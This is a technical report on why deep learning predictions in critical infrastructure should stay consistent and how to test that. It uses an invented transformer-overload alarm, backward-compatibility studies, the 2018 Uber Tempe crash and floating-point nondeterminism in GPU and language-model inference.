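# Prediction consistency in deep learning for critical national infrastructure: why it matters and how to test it

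## Deep learning in essential services, and what consistency means

Prediction consistency means that a model's outputs stay the same, or within a stated tolerance, when nothing relevant to the task has changed. Companies that run electricity, water and transport networks now use predictive models to forecast demand and spot faults. Some of these are deep learning models, which are built by fitting a very large mathematical function to examples. A change that should not matter can alter such a model's answer for a particular piece of equipment on a particular day, even when the model's average accuracy stays the same.

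### Critical national infrastructure

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is the UK government's term for the parts of the country's infrastructure whose loss or compromise could have a major effect on essential services, or a significant effect on national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The term covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, along with the workers who run them. The official definition appears on the *Contact Us* page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security. Because the definition depends on the consequences of loss or compromise, a power company can belong to the energy sector while only some of its equipment is CNI. Each sector's lead government department decides which assets qualify.

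CNI has 13 sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. NPSA gives the number as 13 but lists 14, because it lists data centres separately instead of under communications, where they belong. The government added data centres and cloud infrastructure to CNI in September 2024 as a sub-sector of communications, according to *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), a statement from the science and technology department (DSIT). In June 2026, a Treasury official gave the House of Lords National Resilience Committee the same list of 13, with data centres under communications (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

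American law has a close equivalent. The usual US definition, which Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces to a 2001 statute, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The United States divides them into 16 sectors. The federal cybersecurity agency's list, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, has separate entries for dams, commercial facilities and critical manufacturing, but none for space.

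The EU term closest to this report's subject is narrower because it comes from a rule about AI. The AI Act has a "critical infrastructure" category of high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes as covering critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system used in these areas falls into the category only if its provider intends it as a "safety component".

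### What the models do, and who acts on them

Energy companies increasingly use AI for demand forecasting, system balancing, network planning, asset maintenance, trading, pricing, customer service and billing, according to *AI assurance*, published in June 2026 by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, by the trade association techUK, reports that AI already helps energy, water and transport operators to optimise operations, forecast demand and detect anomalies. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, adds that energy companies run AI on local devices near the equipment to optimise production and distribution without waiting for a remote server.

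All three write about "AI", a much broader term than deep learning. Ofgem's working definition covers any computer system that does tasks usually requiring human intelligence, which would include forecasting methods decades older than today's neural networks. None of the three reports what share of this AI is deep learning. techUK asks the government to map where AI is deployed across CNI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that no complete record exists. These uses therefore show where operators could use a deep learning model, but not how many do.

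One way to sort the uses is by who or what acts on the output. A forecast on a control-room screen is advice, and an engineer can ignore it. If software uses the same forecast to open a valve or move load between circuits without human approval, the output is an automatic action.

The other question is whether the system has a safety function, which EU law now defines fairly exactly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are excluded, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's example of a safety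 component is an AI controller for fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

Whether a system acts automatically is a separate question from whether it is safety-critical. Software that schedules water pumps to run when electricity is cheap acts automatically but may have no safety function. A warning that only appears on a screen may still be a safety component if people's safety depends on its appearing.

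### A transformer alarm, and the vocabulary of machine learning

The rest of this report uses one invented example. An electricity network operator owns several hundred substation transformers, which step voltage down on its way to homes and businesses. Each has a rating, the load it can carry without overheating. In most of the cases below, the transformer's rating is 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the usual unit of transformer capacity). Every day a neural network predicts the next day's peak load on each transformer, and the system raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds the rating. The alarm goes to a control engineer, who can shift some load to a neighbouring transformer or call off planned maintenance. The system's output is therefore advice. Whether the system is also a safety component depends on why the operator installed it and what would happen if it failed.

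A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs here are numbers representing recent loads, the temperature forecast and the day of the week. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple curve to each sum. It repeats this through many layers to produce a single number, here a load in MVA. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. A large network can have millions of weights, none of them chosen by hand.

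Training sets the weights. They start at random values, so the early predictions are useless. The training program runs the network on past days for which the operator knows the true load, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Different sets of weights can fit the past data about equally well, and which set training produces depends partly on the random starting values.

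A computer produces "random" numbers from a formula, and the random seed is the number that starts the formula. The seed determines the starting weights and usually also the order in which the training program goes through the past days. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 therefore produces a different set of weights, even though nothing about the electricity, weather or transformers has changed.

To measure how good the model is, its developers leave some past days out of training and use them as a test set. If the model does well on these days, it has probably learned patterns that hold beyond its training examples. Accuracy figures are normally averages over a test set.

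Finally, the decision threshold is the output value at which a prediction triggers an alarm or an action. In the invented example, it is the rating of 20 MVA. A threshold can make small differences matter. Forecasts of 19.9 and 20.1 MVA differ by about 1%, which is negligible in a forecast, but only the 20.1 MVA forecast raises an alarm.

### Four comparisons

Calling a model inconsistent means little without specifying what stayed fixed and what changed. Four comparisons cover most cases operators encounter in practice. All figures in the table are invented.

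| What stays fixed | What changes | Invented transformer case (rating 20 MVA) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model and its input | Nothing but the run | 19.99 MVA on one run, 20.01 MVA on the next | Repeatability |
| The trained model | The input, slightly | A temperature reading 0.2 °C higher moves the forecast from 19.7 to 20.4 MVA | Input stability |
| The trained model and the day it is forecasting | The time of the forecast, and so the information available | At noon on Monday the forecast for Tuesday's peak is 19.2 MVA; at nine that evening it is 20.6 MVA | Forecast revision |
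| The input and the training procedure | The random seed, or a little of the training data | The model from seed 1 predicts 19.4 MVA, the model from seed 2 predicts 20.3 MVA | Retraining stability |

The two cases in each row fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the engineer gets an alarm in one but not the other. The degree to which this is a fault varies considerably between rows.

Failures of repeatability are the hardest to excuse because nothing has changed between runs, so we expect identical predictions. Engineers call a system with this property deterministic. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, lists deterministic behaviour among the stringent requirements of the infrastructure sectors.

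An input stability requirement has to state how far the output may move when the input changes by up to a given amount. The permitted movement cannot be zero, because a load forecast that ignored temperature would be perfectly stable but not much use. A sensible limit for the input change is the normal error of the instruments. Ofgem points out that AI in the energy system depends on data from physical equipment, including sensors, and a sensor has some error even when it is working properly. If 0.2 °C is within the thermometer's normal error, the two readings in the table could describe the same weather, and a difference of 0.7 MVA between their forecasts is hard to defend. Even so, no useful alarm can keep its decision the same under every small input change, because however smooth the model is, some inputs will put the forecast at 19.99 MVA, where a tiny change is enough to take it over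 the threshold.

A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same future quantity, and it may be justified. Suppose that between noon and nine o'clock on Monday, the weather service cut its temperature forecast for Tuesday by six degrees. People will turn up their heating, so a model that predicted 19.2 MVA at noon should raise its forecast. Now suppose the weather forecast barely changed, but the model still went from 19.2 to 20.6 MVA and was back at 19.3 by midnight. In this case, nothing relevant to the task had changed. Judging a revision therefore requires looking at what new information arrived between the forecasts, not just at the size of the change.

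Retraining stability, unlike the rest, compares two models. It can matter even to an operator that trains no models, because the new model may arrive as a supplier's update; techUK reports that most CNI organisations buy their AI. As with revisions, some change can be welcome. If a new housing estate has joined the network since the last training run, the retrained model should predict more load there. Retraining stability rules out changes caused by the seed or by swapping a few past days in the training data for similar ones.

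### Three neighbouring ideas

Scientific reproducibility concerns whether a finding holds up when others repeat the work. If one research group reports that its method forecasts transformer load with an average error of 3%, and another group trains its own network using the same method and also gets 3%, the finding has been reproduced. The two networks may still give different forecasts for the same transformer on the same day. That difference doesn't affect the finding, but an operator who replaces one network with the other will notice it.

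A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it predicts a 30% chance of overload, an overload occurs about 30% of the time. In an invented test set of 1,000 transformer-days (one transformer on one day), 40 had an overload. A model that predicts a 4% chance for every transformer-day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that predicts 100% for the 40 overloads and 0% for the other 960. If the alarm threshold is 50%, the first model never raises the alarm, while the second raises it for all 40 overloads and at no other time.

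People most often mistake accuracy for consistency. A model that predicts 15 MVA for every transformer on every day is perfectly consistent but useless. It is easier to miss that two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions for the same input. A supplier might well offer matching accuracy figures as evidence that an update is safe to install.

Suppose two models, A and B, each predict whether a transformer will exceed its rating, yes or no, and each is right on 95% of the invented test set, so each makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which their decisions differ. Because there are only two possible answers, A and B agree whenever both are wrong, and they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. If they share *c* errors, A alone is wrong on 50 − *c* cases and B alone on another 50 − *c*, so they disagree on 100 −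 2*c* cases.

The disagreement rate depends on *c*, the number of errors A and B share, which cannbe calculated from their accuracy figures alone. If A and B make the same 50 errors, *c* is 50 and they never disagree. If they share no errors, *c* is 0 and they disagree on 100 cases, or 10%. If their errors were statistically independent, about 2.5 would coincide and the disagreement rate would be about 9.5%, close to the maximum. Models that share training data also tend to share errors, so the rate is likely to be lower in practice, but how much lower has to be measured.

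The same reasoning works for other accuracies. If two models' error rates add up to no more than 100%, their disagreement rate lies between the difference of the error rates and their sum. Accuracy therefore limits how often two models can disagree, but equal accuracy does not show that they behave the same way. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 2% of cases.

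The 40 overloads show most clearly how differently the two models can behave. Suppose A catches all 40 and raises 50 false alarms, while B misses all 40 and raises 10 false alarms, on transformer-days when A raised none. Both models make 50 errors and are 95% accurate, but they disagree on 100 cases, the maximum 10%, including every overload in the invented test set.

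## Why inconsistent predictions are a safety concern

If a supplier replaced model A with model B, the accuracy figure would stay the same, but the operator would miss every overload in the invented test set. This example is deliberately extreme and does not show that inconsistency in general is a safety problem. There are four arguments for this broader claim, which concern the value of past tests, what operators learn about a model, how equipment reacts to a changing output, and how investigators work after an accident. Some apply mainly to decisions made by a person, others mainly to automated decisions.

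### What a test result is evidence of

1. An operator approves a model on the strength of its test results.
2. Those results are evidence about a replacement only if the two models behave alike.
3. A replacement can behave differently even when it is equally or more accurate.

Conclusion: the approval does not cover a replacement until someone shows that the two models behave alike, or tests the replacement afresh.

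A new model can perform better overall than the one it replaces and still fail on many cases the old one got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital. They repeated this 500 times with each of two kinds of model, logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a basic neural network. In all six combinations of task and model, the new model was better at ranking high-risk cases above low-risk ones. But the average compatibility score ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so in the worst combination the new model got wrong an average of 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

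These figures can't be applied directly to a transformer alarm, because going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than a routine retraining. Scores this low are also possible only if the old model was weak or the new one is less accurate. Suppose the old model is right on a share *a* of cases and the score is 0.40. The new model is then right on at most 0.4*a* plus all the cases the old model got wrong, or 1 − 0.6*a* in total. It can be at least as accurate as the old model only if *a* is 62.5% or less. Two models that are each 95% accurate cannot score below about 0.95. For accurate models, the problem is therefore confined to a few cases, but these can include every overload, as A and B show.

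Consistency between models is necessary for reusing old test results, but it isn't sufficient, because test results depend on conditions as well as on the model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US report on systems whose errors can injure people, notes that models trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. The model is the same, but its earlier test results are no longer a good guide to its accuracy. Similarly, a transformer model that did well in three mild winters could lose accuracy in a severe one.

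An operator that replaces a model can't always repeat every test, because some tests take a long time. Running 1,000 old transformer-days through a new model might take minutes, whereas repeating a year-long trial in a live control room takes a year. An operator that updates its model every month therefore has to rely on the old trial, and needs some reason to think that the new model would have behaved in much the same way. If it could repeat every test, it would not need the old results.

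A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency is no substitute for accuracy. If the approved model misses overloads on cold Sunday evenings, a perfectly consistent replacement will miss them too, and a comparison of the two models will show no difference. Consistency does mean that the approved model's test results, good or bad, still apply to the replacement. This has some value when the flaw is known. If engineers already make an extra manual check on Sunday evenings, that check will still cover the hours when the replacement misses overloads.

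None of this depends on who acts on the output, so the argument holds for advisory tools and automatic control alike.

### What operators learn about a model

The Sunday check is an example of something more general, which is that people adapt to the models they work with.

1. People who use a model learn where it tends to be wrong, and override it there.
2. This knowledge improves their decisions.
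3. An update can move the errors to cases where people have learned to trust the model.
4. People take time to notice the move.

Conclusion: an update can make the joint decisions of people and model worse, even if the model itself has become more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

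The same research group tested the steps of this argument in experiments. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn a model's errors at all. The researchers recruited 25 workers for each version of a game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Objects came down a simulated assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects directly and could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

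Workers did learn this, as the gap between their earnings and the best possible earnings shrank over the rounds. One worker, whose Marvin erred on every small circle, first learned to override it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only later worked out that colour was irrelevant. Workers scored higher when the error patterns were simple, and scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. Patterns that held without exception were also easier to learn than partly random ones. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may make the learning look easier than it was.

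The update experiment, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility*, used the same game and the same payoffs. It lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The researchers divided the workers into three groups:

- For one group, the update was compatible and introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong on blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only on small blue squares.
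- For another, the update was incompatible: Marvin now made errors on some objects that it had previously got right.
- For the remaining group, the pattern of errors did not change.

The researchers also compared these groups with workers whose Marvin received no update. The compatible update raised scores, but the incompatible one left workers worse off than no update, even though it made Marvin more accurate. These workers had to relearn where Marvin failed, so their performance dropped after the change and later stabilised.

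The payoffs explain much of this result. A worker who always knew when to accept would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. The improvement was worth at most 0.2 cents a round, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, and accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents, enough to wipe out that gain. The researchers set a high penalty for errors to imitate high-stakes decisions, and a missed overload probably is worse than a needless transfer of load. With a milder penalty, the gain in accuracy might have outweighed the confusion.

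The game also differs from a control room in that Marvin's errors followed a short rule and workers found out immediately whether they had been right. A control engineer has to wait until the next day, and if she shifted load in response to an alarm, she may never find out whether the transformer would have overloaded. She also knows the network, while the game was designed so that workers had no relevant expertise. Slow feedback makes it harder to learn the errors of both the old model and the new one, and an engineer who never learned when the old model failed loses nothing when the new model fails in different cases. The weakest premise for control rooms is therefore that people learn the model's errors at all. An operator could check this by asking its engineers when they distrust the alarm and comparing their answers with the records.

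Later work has focused more on building compatible updates than on confirming that they matter. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, on the reasoning that an update only needs to protect the cases a given person meets. The gains varied widely between users, and some versions of the method had slightly negative average gains. The paper concludes that compatibility is "very likely" to be important for human-AI teams, which is a reasonable summary of the evidence.

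Operators can improve a model and still limit inconsistent predictions. A better model has to change some answers, but it doesn't have to introduce new errors. Suppose the operator replaces model A, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, with a model that makes 30. If those 30 are all among the original 50, the two models disagree on 20 cases and every change is a correction. If all 30 are new, the replacement corrects 50 errors and introduces 30 new ones, so the models disagree on 80 cases. Both replacements are 97% accurate. Any overload missed by the second replacement would be a harmful flip, meaning a case that the approved model handled correctly and its replacement gets wrong in a way that creates a hazard.

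Bansal and colleagues built this distinction into training. To the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, they added a penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 2, an error on a case that the old model handled correctly counts three times as much as any other error. The researchers also tried penalising every departure from the old model's predictions, but this encouraged the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes as well as its successes. With the penalty, they could at first improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements made the model noticeably less accurate. When the loss of accuracy becomes too great, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the research for a general audience, recommends explaining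 to users how the model has changed. For a control room, that could mean a briefing on which transformers the new model handles worse.

So the objection is a good reason not to require that every prediction stay the same, but it is not a reason to accept many new errors. The argument applies mainly to advisory tools, because it depends on someone deciding case by case whether to trust the model. When software acts without a person's approval, the argument applies only to whoever supervises the software.

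### When equipment reacts to every change

Automatic action has a problem of its own, because equipment can respond to every change in an output, including changes that mean nothing.

1. A model's output can move back and forth although little in the world has changed.
2. Another system reacts to each movement, and nothing holds it back.
3. Those reactions do harm, or set off reactions in further systems.

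Conclusion: a changing output can create a hazard even if every individual prediction is nearly right.

In a hypothetical automatic version of the transformer system, software moves load to a neighbouring transformer whenever the forecast exceeds 20 MVA, and moves it back when the forecast drops. Successive forecasts that alternate between 19.9 and 20.1 MVA could all be within 1% of the eventual load, but they would make the switches operate repeatedly, wearing them a little each time. The transferred load also raises the neighbour's forecast, which may trigger a transfer to a third transformer.

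An engineer reviewing the alarms would prevent most of this, because she would see an alarm come and go, look into it and decide once. A simple rule could also prevent it, such as keeping the load where it is for at least six hours after a transfer. The argument therefore depends less on the model than on the safeguards around it. It mostly fails for advisory tools, where the worst likely result is an alarm so erratic that engineers start to ignore it. It holds for automatic action wherever nobody has added such a rule. *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, a TechRadar article by a software executive, makes a similar distinction between recommendations, which can be merely probably right, and processes that control critical operations, which need repeatable results.

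The best-documented accident that fits the argument happened on 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The car's software gave every object it detected a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and what an object with that label would normally be doing. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its new path. If the label was "other", meaning unknown, it treated the object as stationary.

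| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
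| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. The software then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in as a precaution against false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

Inconsistency probably contributed to the collision. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions that could have shown her moving across the road. The National Academies state that this switching between labels delayed the braking, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. But the software also made errors when the label stayed the same long enough to build up some history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and a steady "vehicle"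 label might have produced the same wrong path until the collision.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The changing label seems to have been one of several causes, but the investigation did not separate its effect from that of the wrong labels. A test car is also very different from a power, water or rail network, and the argument so far is not based on any documented incident in one.

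The changing label could also be useful, because a label that changes several times in four seconds is a strong sign that the software has not identified the object. A more cautious design could have slowed the car for that reason alone. Disagreement between forecasts can be useful in the same way. If five networks trained from different seeds give forecasts from 18.9 to 21.3 MVA for one transformer, the past data probably do not determine tomorrow's load, and forcing the networks to agree would hide this. The operator can instead combine the five into an ensemble, a set of separately trained models with a single joint output, then act on that output and show the engineer the range alongside it. Cases with a wide range could then go to her for a decision. She could rely less on a narrow range, because networks that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake.

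Shared mistakes are also the main reason to be wary of uniformity. If five network operators buy the same perfectly consistent model, one blind spot could lead all five to miss overloads on the same cold evening. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns about a related kind of concentration. AI investment is going to a handful of companies, and several large outages have already shown the risk of depending on a few cloud providers. Those outages made services unavailable rather than causing wrong predictions, but in both cases many users share a point of failure.

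Safety engineers therefore sometimes want diversity, meaning two systems different enough that one flaw is unlikely to make both fail. Suppose each of two models misses 2 of the 40 overloads in the invented test set. If the models are copies, they miss the same 2. If their misses were independent, both would miss a given overload 0.25% of the time, or an average of 0.1 overloads in 40. Real pairs would probably fall somewhere in between. Raising the alarm whenever either model does would also produce more false alarms. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have served as a second system in Uber's car, but Uber had set it to switch off while the test software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

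Diversity and consistency are compatible as long as they apply to different comparisons. An operator can require its forecasting model to behave much the same from one month to the next, and also require the backup to work differently from that model. The objection does count against any policy that aims for identical models across a whole sector.

### Reconstructing what happened

The Tempe timeline exists only because the car recorded what its software was doing. Some people would go further and say that a system can't be properly investigated unless its behaviour is repeatable.

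1. After a failure, investigators must establish why the system acted as it did.
2. To do this, they give the recorded inputs to the model again and look at its outputs.
3. If the outputs vary from run to run, or the operator has replaced the model, this does not reveal what happened.

Conclusion: investigators can explain a system's failures only if its outputs are repeatable.

Investigators with good records can establish what a system did without rerunning the model. In one crash investigation, Uber gave the NTSB a dataset covering about 39 minutes of driving on public roads and a playback of the sensor readings before the crash. Investigators built their timeline from what the car had recorded that night, so it would hold even if the software behaved differently on a second run.

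They are less useful for working out what would have prevented the accident. A later simulation recreated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, the new version detected the pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have braked in time to avoid her. If that software braked in only seven runs out of ten, a single successful simulation would prove little. Even if every run gave the same result, there would be some doubt about the reason, because the new version both labelled her correctly and kept an object's history when its label changed.

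Suppose a transformer overheats on a night when no alarm sounded. The logged forecast was 19.99 MVA, but when investigators rerun the model, it gives 20.01 MVA, enough to raise the alarm. They have to determine whether someone altered the log, whether the stored input is incomplete, or whether the model's output simply varies by that much. If the operator deleted the old weights at the last retraining, the investigators cannot rerun the model at all. Keeping the weights, inputs and software version would make a rerun possible at fairly low cost.

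The argument still supports a requirement for good records, and repeatability is a strong advantage when investigators want to test explanations. Records are needed even when a model only gives advice, since investigators need to know what the engineer saw on her screen. They matter more when the model acts automatically because there is no engineer to interview. Repeatability also gives a consistently wrong model one advantage over an erratic one, because engineers can reproduce the fault and check that they have fixed it.

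### How long advice stays advice

The distinction between advisory tools and automatic action assumes that the engineer can still reject the tool's advice. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (Mail & Guardian, 2026), an opinion article about electricity control rooms, gives reasons to doubt that engineers will keep this ability. If operators stop practising a task by hand and lose their other sources of information, they may keep the formal power to override a system but be unable to work without it. The article proposes that control rooms sometimes run with part of the AI unavailable, so that staff find out which decisions become slower and which operations have to stop. It presents no measurements, but other sources raise related concerns. The National Academies cite research in which human monitoring broke down as tasks became more complex and people had more robots to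 supervise. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to displace human labour in infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene while something is going wrong.

In the Tempe crash, the operator was supposed to supervise the automation but was distracted for a long time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it described her distraction as a typical effect of growing complacent about automation.

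Workload could have a similar effect on the transformer alarm. An engineer who gets five alarms in an evening can look into each one. If she gets sixty, she may well start approving every transfer, and the system then works as if it were automatic, with a short delay. All the hazards of a changing output would then apply, even if the operator still classified the system as advisory. The operator could check its logs to see whether engineers ever reject the false alarms.

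## The same model and input, run twice

A trained network is a fixed list of multiplications and additions, so the same input should always give the same output, and often it does. When the outputs differ and nobody has added randomness on purpose, the cause is usually that computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. The differences are normally tiny, but they can determine whether an alarm sounds, and in a language model they can change most of an answer.

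### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 20.0, 0.04 and 0.04 to get the load in MVA on a transformer rated at 20 MVA. Working from left to right, it gets 20.04, which it rounds to 20.0. Adding the other 0.04 gives the same result. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08 and then 20.08, which it rounds to 20.1. Only this second total exceeds the transformer's rating.

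Real number formats are binary and most keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Three formats are common in neural networks. The last column of this table shows how finely each can express a load near 20 MVA.

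| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Gap between neighbouring values near 20 MVA |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 23 | 0.000002 MVA |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 10 | 0.016 MVA |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 7 | 0.125 MVA |

A forecast stored in BF16 can be 20 MVA or 20.125 MVA but nothing in between. Longer formats reduce the effect of the order of addition but don't remove it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one example in which reordering a three-number sum changes the last digit in BF16 but not in FP32, and another in which it changes the last digit in both.

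### What changes the order

Large networks usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. To add up thousands of numbers quickly, a GPU can split them among its cores and then add the subtotals. Software libraries divide the work in different ways. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), one version of NVIDIA's library offered about ten algorithms for one common operation, mathematically equivalent but numerically different.

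This explains why a new chip or library can change the last digits, but not why they change when the chip and library stay the same. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation for language models. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. It argues that the variation comes from changes in the size of the batch, the set of inputs that the computer processes together. Each core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores, which changes the order of addition. The batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it, so the same question can get a different answer at a busy time.

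A change in batch size could also mislead an investigator. Suppose the network operator runs its forecasting model on 300 transformers in one batch each evening. After one overheats, an engineer reruns the model for that transformer alone. The model, input and chip are the same, but the last digits of the forecast may differ only because the batch size has changed from 300 to 1.

The order in which cores finish does affect the output of some operations. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips, describes one such operation from image networks. Given the same input, the operation gave repeatable results on NVIDIA hardware but three different outputs over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

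### When a tiny difference grows

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text, and using the longer text to choose the next. Rounding can change which token it chooses only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, but after one change, every later choice starts from different text. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead.

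In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in batches of varying size, with answers of 512 tokens. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

A load forecast is different because the output is usually a single number. Rounding changes the decision only if that number is very close to the threshold. Some forecasting models use their prediction for one hour to make the next, but they pass on a slightly different number rather than a different word, so the error doesn't necessarily grow.

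### Measurements on language models

Yuan and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so in theory the set-up should have made no difference to their output.

The largest effect was on the mathematics test AIME'24, where one model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In FP32 its accuracy did not vary. The test has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Changes in wording are a poor guide to changes in accuracy. On MATH500, a larger mathematics test, the same model's wording in BF16 diverged on more than 90% of the questions, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. In FP32 the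 wording diverged on 2.2% of the questions.

Thinking Machines Lab kept its set-up fixed, asked a much larger model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the operations so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical.

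Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of each by comparing the models' raw scores bit for bit. With a Llama model, three of the four versions matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating an answer token by token and processing the same text in larger pieces. With a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change a word, and the researchers don't claim that each one is a bug. Even so, an operator that needs repeatable results should test the deterministic mode with its own model before relying on it.

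### What determinism costs

Batch-independent computation is slower because it gives up the fastest way of splitting up each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends batch-independent computation mainly for debugging and reproducibility. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on a shared server, all of them had to use the slower method even though only one needed a repeatable answer, and total output fell by 56%.

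Their alternative is to generate text the fast way, check it in blocks of fixed size, and redo any part that fails the check. More than half of the requests needed nothing redone, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size of each batch, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-independent computation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% extra delay, but the developers measured their own system, using quantised (compressed) arithmetic and a fixed set of software. These figures measure different things on different workloads, so they don't show which method has the least overhead.

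The other remedy is to use a longer number format. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. They also tested storing weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

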